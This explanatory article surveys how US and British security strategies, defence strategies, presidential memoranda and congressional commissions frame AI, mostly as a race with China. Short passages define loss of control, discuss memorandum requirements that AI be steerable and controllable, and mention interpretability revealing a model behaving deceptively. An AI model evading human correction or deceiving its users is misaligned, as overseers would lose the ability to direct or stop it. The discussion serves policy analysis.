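# Artificial intelligence in national security strategies and government-commissioned threat reports

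## What these documents are and who writes them

A national security strategy is a government's top-level public statement of its interests, the threats to them and how it plans to respond. The narrower documents below it are defence strategies for the armed forces, threat assessments by intelligence agencies, reports by commissions that a legislature sets up, and studies that a ministry buys from an outside body. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject in all of these. Most of the documents treat AI as a capability in which their country has to lead, or at least keep up. A few treat advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, whoever builds it.

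The weight of a statement about AI depends largely on the kind of document it appears in. In a newspaper, a statement signed by a President can look much the same as one written by a paid contractor.

### National security strategies

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the US Department of Defense, requires the President to send Congress a report on national security strategy every year, on the same day as the budget. The requirement is now in title 50 of the U.S. Code. Since 1999, a new President has also had to submit a report within 150 days of taking office. Each report must cover the country's vital interests, the commitments and defence capabilities needed to deter aggression, the planned uses of political, economic and military power, and whether the country's capabilities are adequate to the strategy. The law names no particular threat, so the President decides which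 ones to include.

The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, typically compile the National Security Strategy for the President's signature, according to the U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)* page. Congress is the formal reader, but not the only one. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *National Security Strategy* describes three uses for such a document: it can guide departments' budgets and plans, help the executive justify its requests for money, and tell audiences at home and abroad what the government intends.

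Presidents have often missed the deadlines, and the statute contains no penalty for lateness. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents sent Congress a strategy every year from 1987 to 2000 except 1989 and 1992, but George W. Bush sent only two in eight years. *Trump Administration Releases 2025 National Security Strategy* (Pompilio, 2025) reports that the second Trump administration released its strategy on 4 December 2025. The 150-day deadline had passed more than five months earlier.

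It also gives the strategy no force over anyone outside the executive branch, and within that branch the strategy matters about as much as the President wants it to. The Congressional Research Service found that the strategies up to 2013 ignored limits on resources and usually did not rank their objectives or say which agency should do what, though the law did not require them to. *The 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more critical, saying that such documents more often supply "a post hoc rationale for an array of activities". Nearly two weeks after the 2025 strategy came out, Congress passed a defence authorization bill of about $901 billion. EurAsian Times' *Trump’s ‘America First’ NSS Sidelined* says that the strategy shows an administration's priorities, while the bill mandates continued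 commitments and limits what the executive may do.

No Act of Parliament requires British governments to publish a national security strategy, but by convention they have done so since 2008, choosing the timing and titles themselves. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, published the latest in June 2025. The strategy's stated purposes are to "identify the main challenges we face as a nation", describe the principles behind the government's approach and explain what the government will do. The Prime Minister chairs the National Security Council, where ministers with security responsibilities meet, and the National Security Adviser and deputies run its secretariat.

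Parliament examines the British strategy after the government publishes it. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, with members from both Houses, reported in March 2026 that it could not tell which departments were responsible for which parts of the 2025 strategy. It had been unable to question the National Security Adviser in public, though its predecessors had done so in every earlier parliament, and the science and technology department declined to send a minister to its concluding session. The committee asked for annual progress reports but cannot compel the government to produce them. The American statute and the British convention therefore differ less in practice than on paper, because in neither country will anyone enforce a rule against a government that publishes late or drops a commitment.

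### Defence strategies and reviews

A defence strategy or defence review sets out what the armed forces should prepare for and buy. For twenty years the Pentagon's version was the Quadrennial Defense Review. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) attributes its replacement to dissatisfaction with the review process and its results. Congress required a National Defense Strategy instead in the defence authorization act for the 2017 fiscal year, and Secretary of Defense James Mattis released the first one under the new law in January 2018.

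The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section requires the Secretary to issue the strategy every four years, with the advice of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and in support of the President's most recent security strategy. The strategy must set out priority missions, a way of choosing among threats, the size and shape of the forces, and the main investments of the next five years. It must also list the most critical threats "posed by state or non-state actors", along with threats to the resilience of military bases. An AI accident does not fit that wording well, but the list is a minimum, so the Secretary could also cover such accidents.

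This document is binding only within the Department of Defense, and indirectly. Each February the Secretary must turn it into planning guidance that sets goals, priorities and fiscal limits, and the services and agencies prepare their budget proposals under that guidance.

In theory, the President's strategy informs the Secretary's, which informs the generals'. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes a less orderly process. Officials drafted the 2025 security strategy and the 2026 defence strategy at the same time, as often happens, and the defence strategy reads as another statement of policy, although one would expect a plan for carrying out the security strategy. The analysts counted 47 references to the President in the defence strategy.

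In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence published its Strategic Defence Review before the national security strategy, although in theory the higher-level strategy comes first. Some witnesses told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that this had tilted the strategy towards military power and away from conflict prevention. The defence review also has a more detailed timetable for its recommendations, and readers who want to know what a British government has promised to do, and by when, will often find more in the defence review than in the security strategy.

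### Threat assessments, commissions and commissioned studies

Intelligence agencies write threat assessments. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence publishes one each year, as the law requires, and presents it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The agencies agree on the wording, so the assessment represents their collective judgement of what other states and groups can do and intend to do. They deliberately leave out policy recommendations, and the President may decide not to act on a growing threat they report.

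A legislature that wants advice from outside the executive can create a commission. Congress has done so from time to time on nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2025) describes the most recent case, a bipartisan panel of 12 members created by the 2022 defence authorization act. Typically, the leaders of both parties choose the members, the members and their staff draft the report, and the administration cannot veto its conclusions, though it does not have to follow them. Commissions get their influence from their members, some of whom are former or serving legislators, and from recommendations that a sympathetic committee can copy into a bill.

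The last kind is the commissioned study, which a government department orders and pays for and an outside body writes. The contractor is responsible for the contents, and a notice near the front usually warns that the views are not the government's. The best-known example on AI is the 2024 Gladstone report, which the US State Department paid for. The primary readers of a commissioned study are the officials who ordered it, and they are free to shelve it. Payment shows that someone in the department thought the question was worth asking, but it is little evidence of whether they liked the findings.

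These kinds of document can overlap. In 1991, Congress created a commission on the future of US nuclear weapons and the safety of Soviet ones. A provision still recorded in the U.S. Code required the commission to obtain a study from the National Academy of Sciences. That was a commissioned study inside a commission's report, so a reader quoting it could have credited any of three authors.

### Public and classified versions

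Many of these documents exist in classified and unclassified forms. The Goldwater-Nichols Act originally required the President to send Congress the security strategy in both. In practice the strategy was the unclassified document, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2015) noted. In 2016 Congress tried to make the classified report the main one, with an optional public summary. The drafters of the amendment misquoted the words they meant to replace, adding a second "form" that was not in the statute, so the change could not take effect. Congress passed a corrected version in 2019. Under the current U.S. Code, Presidents don't have to publish a security strategy, but they still do because they want the audience.

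Congress has moved the other way on the defence strategy. It first required a classified document with an unclassified summary. According to CSIS, members thought the earlier public reviews had avoided hard trade-offs and hoped a classified document would be more candid. The public got much less detail as a result, since the reviews averaged 86 pages and the published strategies average 18. The Biden administration's contained no numbers apart from dates. In 2022 Congress changed the rule. The Secretary must now give the defence committees both versions, and under the U.S. Code the unclassified one "may not be a summary of the classified document". Yet CSIS still describes the published text as an unclassified summary of something longer. Either its analysts are using the old term or the Pentagon is not following the new rule. The analysts could not establish whether a fuller classified version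 of the 2026 strategy exists.

The classified and public versions of a strategy can differ widely. According to CSIS, classified interim guidance that the Pentagon circulated in March 2025 reportedly made a Chinese seizure of Taiwan the "sole pacing scenario", meaning the one war against which the department should measure its forces. The public strategy of January 2026 does not mention Taiwan. If that report is accurate, the omission of a topic from a public strategy, including AI, is poor evidence that officials are unconcerned about it.

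British governments also withhold information, though no statute sets out how they should do it. Ministers completed an audit of relations with China in June 2025, alongside the strategy, but did not publish it. David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that "most of the detail is not disclosable without damaging our national interests". The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some information, such as its internal deadlines for the strategy, but pointed out that nobody outside government can check progress against deadlines they have not seen.

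### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's list of possible emergencies, ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain's is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, such as a pandemic or the loss of the electricity grid, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and plot it on a chart. The main readers are the local councils, emergency services, hospitals and infrastructure companies that would have to cope with the emergency. For each serious risk, a lead department in Whitehall must make sure that response and recovery plans exist.

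A register therefore has quite a different purpose from a strategy. A strategy starts from what the country wants and who stands in its way, then sets out what the government will do. A register starts from the emergency. Whether a storm, a saboteur or a software fault cut off the power makes only some difference to the engineer who has to restore it. A danger with no enemy behind it might fit more easily into a register than into a strategy, although registers have difficulty with events that have never happened and whose likelihood nobody can estimate from past cases.

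The distinction is not strict. In its 2026 report, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked for the next register to take account of cuts to British and allied soft power. Those cuts are a policy choice with slow effects rather than an emergency in the usual sense.

### The terms, and two ways of framing AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a 2023 warning about frontier AI concerned much weaker systems than a 2026 warning does. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. Official authors define it in different ways or not at all, so two documents that mention AGI may be about different things. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

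Two further terms, weaponization and loss of control, describe dangers that are easy to confuse. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a government uses a model to break into a power company's network or a terrorist group uses one to help design a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike weaponization, it can happen without anyone intending harm, and the system could belong to one's own side.

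The competition framing presents AI mainly as a capability in which one's own state must lead or avoid falling behind. For example, the 2025 US strategy, as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, includes among the country's "core, vital interests" that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". The catastrophic-risk framing presents advanced AI as a possible cause of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whoever builds it. In the Gladstone report's worst case, AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species".

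One way to tell the framings apart is to ask whether the danger would go away if one's own side held the technology. In the competition framing it mostly would, but in the catastrophic-risk framing that alone would not remove it. The test works better on passages than on whole documents, because a single document can contain both framings. For example, a report may warn about losing control of advanced AI but also argue that a careful country should build it first, and so recommend both safety research and faster development.

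## AI as a contest for national power: US security and defence strategies since 2017

Between December 2017 and June 2026, the US government issued ten documents that show how it connects AI with national power: three National Security Strategies, three National Defense Strategies, two presidential memoranda, an action plan and an AI strategy for the armed forces. Nearly all of them treat AI as a capability in which the country has to stay ahead of its rivals. They differ more on how much caution should go with that aim. The memoranda are the better guide to what officials had to do, because they give agencies tasks and dates, while the strategies mostly state goals.

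### The strategies of 2017 to 2022

In the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), the first Trump administration argued that American policy had for two decades assumed that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals such as China and Russia into "trustworthy partners". It said this assumption had mostly proved false, and it expected long-term political, economic and military competition instead.

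The introduction to the 2017 National Security Strategy compares data to energy as a source of wealth and strategic position. It says the country must use data well to keep its economy growing, prevail against hostile ideologies and build the most effective military. The introduction does not mention AI, but machine-learning systems get their abilities from data, so this looks like an early form of the argument that later officials made about AI.

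On technology, the administration mainly feared that competitors would steal it or catch up. It put research and innovation under the heading of prosperity, next to trade and energy, and promised to protect the economy from competitors who "unfairly acquire our intellectual property". But its strategy also treated biology as a field that could be dangerous no matter who held the technology. The White House warned that biological incidents could cause "catastrophic loss of life", whether they started with an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak, and it promised to work with partners so that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had safety measures in place.

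The Pentagon's January 2018 strategy applied the same view of rivals to the armed forces. As CSIS quotes it, "interstate strategic competition, not terrorism" had become the main national security concern. The Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy put China first, as the "pacing threat", and called Russia an "acute threat".

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the 2018 and 2022 defence strategies both treated AI and other emerging technologies as "the cornerstone of American military dominance". DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) counted more than 20 references to technology in the 2018 strategy and more than 70 in the 2022 one. These counts cover technology in general, so they are only weak evidence about AI, but they fit her reading that officials in those years saw the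 contest with China as largely a technological one.

In the preface to his *National Security Strategy* (October 2022), President Biden promised both to "outmaneuver our geopolitical competitors" and to tackle challenges that countries share. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that his administration intended to invest in advanced technologies, including AI, quantum systems, missile defence, and space and cyber capabilities. The investment supported what the administration called integrated deterrence, in which a rival seeking an advantage in one domain, such as cyberspace, should expect an American response in several others and so decide that the attempt isn't worthwhile.

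### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan

In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which is devoted to AI. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives its full title, which lists three aims: advancing US leadership in AI, harnessing AI for national security, and fostering the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Safety comes last, but none of the other nine documents mentions it in the title.

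The orders likewise combined adoption with safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* reported that agencies had to propose simpler ways of buying AI, so that they could work with companies new to government contracts. The memorandum also required a framework for governing AI and managing its risks in national security. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, agencies were to adopt AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. Biden's officials therefore worried both that the United States would fall behind and that its government could do harm with its own AI.

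The memorandum was in line with Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI. By July 2025 the second Trump administration had rescinded that order, but it left the memorandum in place for more than ten months after that. Officials whom the new administration had told to speed up were therefore still subject, at least formally, to Biden's instructions on managing risk.

The administration called its plan *Winning the Race*. The first section, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with the claim that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The administration expected private companies to achieve this if the government did not slow them down. The plan therefore recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related money. It also called for a review of the Federal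 Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to ensure that none unduly burdened AI innovation.

America's AI Action Plan describes slow adoption by large, established organizations as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. For national security, it recommends regular comparisons of how far the American, rival and adversary security establishments have adopted AI, along with more intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also supports open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, partly for competitive reasons. American open models could become global standards if businesses and researchers around the world build on them, and the plan says they have "geostrategic value" for that reason.

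AGORA's text of the plan also has a section on interpretability and control. It acknowledges that technologists know in general terms how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan recommends that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency lead a programme to work out what happens inside a model, keep it under control, and make it resist deliberate attempts to mislead it. Government and university researchers would also hold a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and federal agencies would meet at least twice a year to compare methods of evaluating them.

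The document justifies this work on the grounds that unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other settings "where lives are at stake". It presents the research as a way to get more out of AI, and does not mention any wider danger from systems that people cannot control. The research might also help reduce that danger. A method that shows an officer why a model recommended a target could also show a safety researcher that the model was behaving deceptively.

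### How often the current strategies mention AI

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) mentions AI five times in 29 pages. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 23 January, mentions it once. By then President Trump had renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, although CSIS points out that the old name is still its legal name.

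The table counts every mention of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the text and sorts each one by what the sentence is about. A full name followed by its abbreviation counts as one mention.

| Subject of the mention | National Security Strategy, 2025 | National Defense Strategy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, industrial or standards lead | 4 (standards, energy, Gulf partnerships, Middle East investment) | 1 (defence production) |
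| Military use | 1 (technologies that will decide military power) | 0 |
| Misuse by others | 0 | 0 |
| Accident or loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

The White House's strategy mentions AI most prominently in its list of vital interests, in an item on American technology and standards. The administration also expects cheap and abundant energy to help the country keep its advantage in AI. Trump's trip to the Persian Gulf in May 2025 won support there for what the strategy calls "America's superior AI technology", and the strategy lists AI among the industries in which the administration expects the Middle East to invest. The only military mention is in the chapter on Asia, which names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems as technologies that will "decide the future of military power".

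Some of the sorting is debatable. The mention in the defence strategy is about factories that make weapons, so another reader could call it military. Cheap energy for AI could help the armed forces as well as the economy. Moving these mentions would change the first two rows of the table, but not the zeros for misuse and loss of control.

The zeros are less informative than they look. The 2025 strategy says it deliberately leaves things out, because earlier strategies had become bloated by covering every region and issue. It also calls for national infrastructure that can "prevent or mitigate any events that might harm the American people", which is broad enough to include an AI accident. Even so, it says the country must focus on the interests on its short list above all others, and that list includes leadership in AI but not AI safety. Strategies of this kind can also cover dangers that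 no enemy is behind. The 2017 strategy covered laboratory accidents, and according to CSIS the 2022 defence strategy described climate change as "potentially catastrophic".

A sentence in the 2026 defence strategy gives AI as an example of the new technology that the Department of War wants to adopt to make more weapons faster. DefenseScoop reports that the word "technology" appears only in that sentence, compared with more than 70 references in the 2022 strategy. Part of the fall might be due to a difference in length. The Biden administration published its nuclear review as an addendum to its defence strategy, and the article does not say whether the count included it.

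Pettyjohn thinks the omission matters because a defence strategy is supposed to set the priorities that later drive investment. She sees it as a bet that the United States can "out-produce China rather than out-think them", and expects the country to lose that bet because China has more shipyards, more manufacturing capacity and a larger industrial workforce. Her objection to the strategy as a guide for planners is reasonable, but it gives an incomplete picture of the department's plans, because two weeks earlier Hegseth had signed a six-page strategy on AI alone.

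### The armed forces' AI strategy of January 2026

In that document, dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) calls the military adoption of AI a race that commercial innovation is speeding up. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, one that redesigns its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. He uses the phrase "Military AI Dominance" several times. The defence strategy he signed two weeks later is more modest about China. It states that the United States does not seek to dominate China and that the goal is to prevent anyone from dominating the United States or its allies.

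The Secretary's main fear is moving too slowly, and he tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment". In AI research, it means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and in that sense he ranks a central safety problem below delay. But the sentence appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant the common office sense of getting several departments to agree.

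Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how to work. In one, elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third aims to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons within hours. The largest would give leading commercial models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, at every classification level. Each project has a single accountable leader who reports progress monthly, and its first users had to demonstrate it within six months.

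Other orders apply across the department:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
- Anyone who refuses that office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
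- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include a clause that allows "any lawful use".

Under the 30-day rule, the department has about a month to find a model's faults before soldiers and analysts start to rely on it, unless the developer shares the model before release. Hegseth also wants officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification. He still wants feedback from operators, who would try systems in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This method suits faults that are easy to see and correct, but it would work less well for failures that are rare or that do serious damage the first time.

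The Department of War also gives "responsible AI" a new meaning. Hegseth wants models without ideological "tuning" that stops them from answering truthfully, and without usage policies that restrict lawful military applications. Under the new contract clause, the law would set the limits on how the armed forces use a model, and the company that built it could not add its own. The passage's heading, about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", reappears almost word for word in the defence strategy, where it refers to foreign policy in general. Apart from the remark about alignment, the public text, which has a classified annex, does not discuss AI systems that might act against their users' intentions.

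### The argument for competing

These documents contain a serious case for putting the competition first, though none sets it out in full. The case starts from the claim that rivals will build military AI whatever the United States does. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) said that competitors had gone on developing AI and autonomous technologies for war and intelligence "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is true, rivals would still build such systems if the United States held back, and would be more likely to have the best ones.

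The White House has also argued that American strength prevents wars. In 2017 it wrote that when America does not lead, "malign actors fill the void", and that weakness invites challenges while strength deters them. In 2025 it added that the technology sector supports the economy, gives the military better equipment and increases American influence abroad. In its account, a strong economy funds deterrence, and deterrence allows a more disciplined economic policy, which in turn funds more deterrence. It concluded that staying ahead in the economy and in technology is the surest way to prevent a major war over the long term. On this view, people who dislike war should want the United States to lead in AI, because that lead helps to keep the peace.

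Hegseth argues that the armed forces should adopt AI quickly. The Department of War lists American advantages that it believes rivals lack: computing power, inventive companies, deep capital markets and data from twenty years of military and intelligence operations. The armed forces benefit from these advantages only if they use them. Frontier models are improving so quickly that a force relying on models even a few months old gives up part of the lead that its country's companies created.

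The interest in standards follows from similar reasoning. According to the 2025 strategy, other countries face a choice between an American-led world and a parallel one influenced by "countries on the other side of the world". The administration hopes to affect that choice with inducements such as technology sharing, defence sales and access to American capital markets. A government that builds its economy on American chips and models would find changing sides later expensive. The strategy does not state this last point, but it is the most natural explanation for why it counts technical standards as a vital national interest.

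The White House also makes a moral case, saying that AI can protect American soldiers and enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians, and that the people who use it answer to an elected President through the chain of command. Someone who accepts this and the same document's claims about rivals will think it matters a great deal which country leads in AI.

Much of the case for speed rests on assertion. The White House wrote in 2025 that America still held "the dominant position" in key technologies, but it offered no measure of the lead in AI or of how fast others were closing it. Without one, it is hard to judge how long the country could delay without losing its lead, and the case for speed depends on that. The case is also about danger from rivals, so it gives little guidance on what to do if an American system is unreliable. The June 2026 memorandum covers that problem in more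 detail than any of the strategies.

### Testing and control in the June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, under the headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Most of what it says about safety comes under assurance. The White House requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

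- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended use.
- Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed".

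Controllability and steerability come close to the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe. Controllability, as the memorandum defines it, is roughly the opposite of loss of control, and steerability resembles alignment. But the memorandum does not specify how controllable a system must be, or what an agency should do with a useful system that isn't controllable enough.

Much of the assurance section concerns outside control over AI systems on which American forces depend. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of these systems, disable or degrade them, or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The fear is that a supplier could withdraw a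 model during a war. One side effect is that a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a model already in military use could not withdraw or repair it without the government's agreement.

The memorandum gave the Secretary of War until 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. By the same date, senior officials had to plan for more secure computing facilities, including a range for testing AI. By 3 October, defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating and verifying AI systems, along with a joint strategy for managing AI risk. The President also told agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but none of its public orders uses the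 term. The classified annex, also due in September, may use it.

These orders are in tension with those Hegseth gave five months earlier. Both men want the newest models in service quickly, but Hegseth saw testing as a possible source of delay, while the President calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. Good standard methods could satisfy both men by making testing faster. If they cannot, the President's version should prevail, because the White House orders the Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies to align all their relevant policies with the memorandum.

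Many of these systems come from private developers. According to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. On 2 June, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government test their advanced models, though participation is voluntary. MeriTalk reports that developers would submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. If they comply, officials could examine a model before the Pentagon's own 30-day period starts.

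Trump's memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum, along with the guidance agencies had issued under it. The White House fact sheet says that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had led to a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. It gives no examples of either. The second criticism is a little surprising, since Biden had told agencies to make it easier for new companies to sell to them, though that instruction may not have had much effect.

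Some critics think the replacement is weaker. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The text forbids the national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible. But its closing provisions state that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so compliance depends on the officials it binds. Biden's guidance also lapsed on the day Trump signed, while officials had until September to issue the new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

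## AGI as a race with China: congressional commissions and their successors

Presidents and defence secretaries have mostly written about AI as a broad field in which the United States should stay ahead. The narrower idea of racing China to build AGI entered official documents through Congress. In March 2021, one congressional commission urged the country to win a competition in AI generally. In November 2024, another recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Congress has not funded that programme, but it has ordered the Pentagon to start planning for AGI.

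### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Their mandate, as quoted in NSCAI's *The Final Report* (2021), was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for the country's security and defence needs, rather than to consider whether AI should advance.

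Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. These companies sell computing services to the government and stood to gain from the spending that the commission recommended. That stake doesn't make the advice wrong, and in 2021 it would have been hard to find many experts without one. By its own count, the commission also held hundreds of discussions, with ethicists and diplomats as well as engineers and soldiers.

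The National Security Commission on AI approved its final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its main finding was that the United States was unprepared. The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds* reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, predicted that AI tools would become "weapons of first resort", especially between great powers. Inside Defense (2021) observed that the commission approached most of its subjects in terms of competition with China. The Washington Times quotes the commission's central demand: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China."

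In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and that the race for supremacy in it is not like the race to the moon. The space race had an obvious end in the first moon landing, whereas a country in the contest the commission described could lead in chips, fall behind in talent, and go on competing in both indefinitely.

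The spending proposals were broad for the same reason. According to VentureBeat, the commission described $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people as a "modest down payment". It expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions in the following years. It compared the effort to building the interstate highways in the 1950s, which suggests a project that benefits almost everyone rather than a race to be won. It wanted federal funding for AI research outside defence to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

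AGI had little place in this plan, and none of the report's 16 chapters is about it. The chapters closest to safety, which are also listed in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), cover "justified confidence" in AI systems, autonomous weapons, and privacy and civil liberties. For the commissioners, safety mainly meant that a system should work as its users expect and that automated weapons should not start or widen a war by mistake. They asked the government to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that rivals would obey it. These precautions were for the kinds of system the armed forces expected to buy in the 2020s. The report came out 20 months before ChatGPT, when few officials in Washington talked about AGI.

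The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. He chairs it, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, runs it. Its model was a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller sponsored and Henry Kissinger directed. The project has no mandate from Congress, so nobody in government has to receive or answer its reports. But it can choose its own subjects and, unlike a temporary commission, keep lobbying for its recommendations as long as it has money. Schmidt's views on AGI have since changed in a way that the commission's readers might not have expected.

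### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is older than NSCAI and, unlike it, permanent. Congress created it in October 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. It must report every year on how trade and economic relations with China affect American security, and recommend laws where appropriate, according to the website that hosts its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the members. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner appointed by the Democrat Chuck Schumer, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress had wanted someone to "keep tabs on both China and the executive branch".

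On 19 November 2024 the commission released its annual report with 32 recommendations. The first urged Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation did not specify a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. In the original Manhattan Project of the 1940s, the government owned the laboratories and the bomb, whereas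 under this proposal it would have paid private companies to build AGI. The recommendation did not specify who would own or control the result.

The evidence in the report was mostly about technology in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as writing that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. It also lists the commission's findings that China expected AI to play a central role in its future military strategy, had invested heavily in training people in AI, and published more AI research articles than the United States. All of this could be true of a country with no interest in AGI. An army can use AI to choose targets or plan supplies without wanting a machine that outperforms every human expert, and a count of articles measures only the volume of research, although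 a few results in the field matter much more than the rest.

On the day of the report's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely called its evidence "threadbare". His article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* described the recommendation as a call for a militarized race to superintelligence. Lovely agreed with a remark on X that it was telling that the commissioners had not called for an "Apollo Project". The Manhattan Project was a secret programme to build a weapon, whereas Apollo was a civilian programme that the world could watch.

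Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the idea to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a fair point about why AGI might matter, but it does not address Lovely's complaint about the evidence for the race.

Kuiken and his colleague Leland Miller have described the commission's work in a way that suggests a better reply, although they were discussing its annual reports in general and not answering Lovely. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that members of Congress spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks at problems on the horizon or beyond it. On that view, the commissioners have to raise a subject before the evidence is complete, because if they wait for proof their warning will come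 too late to be useful. That would justify asking Congress to study AGI, or to find out what China was doing about it, but it is a weaker defence of telling Congress to begin a crash programme.

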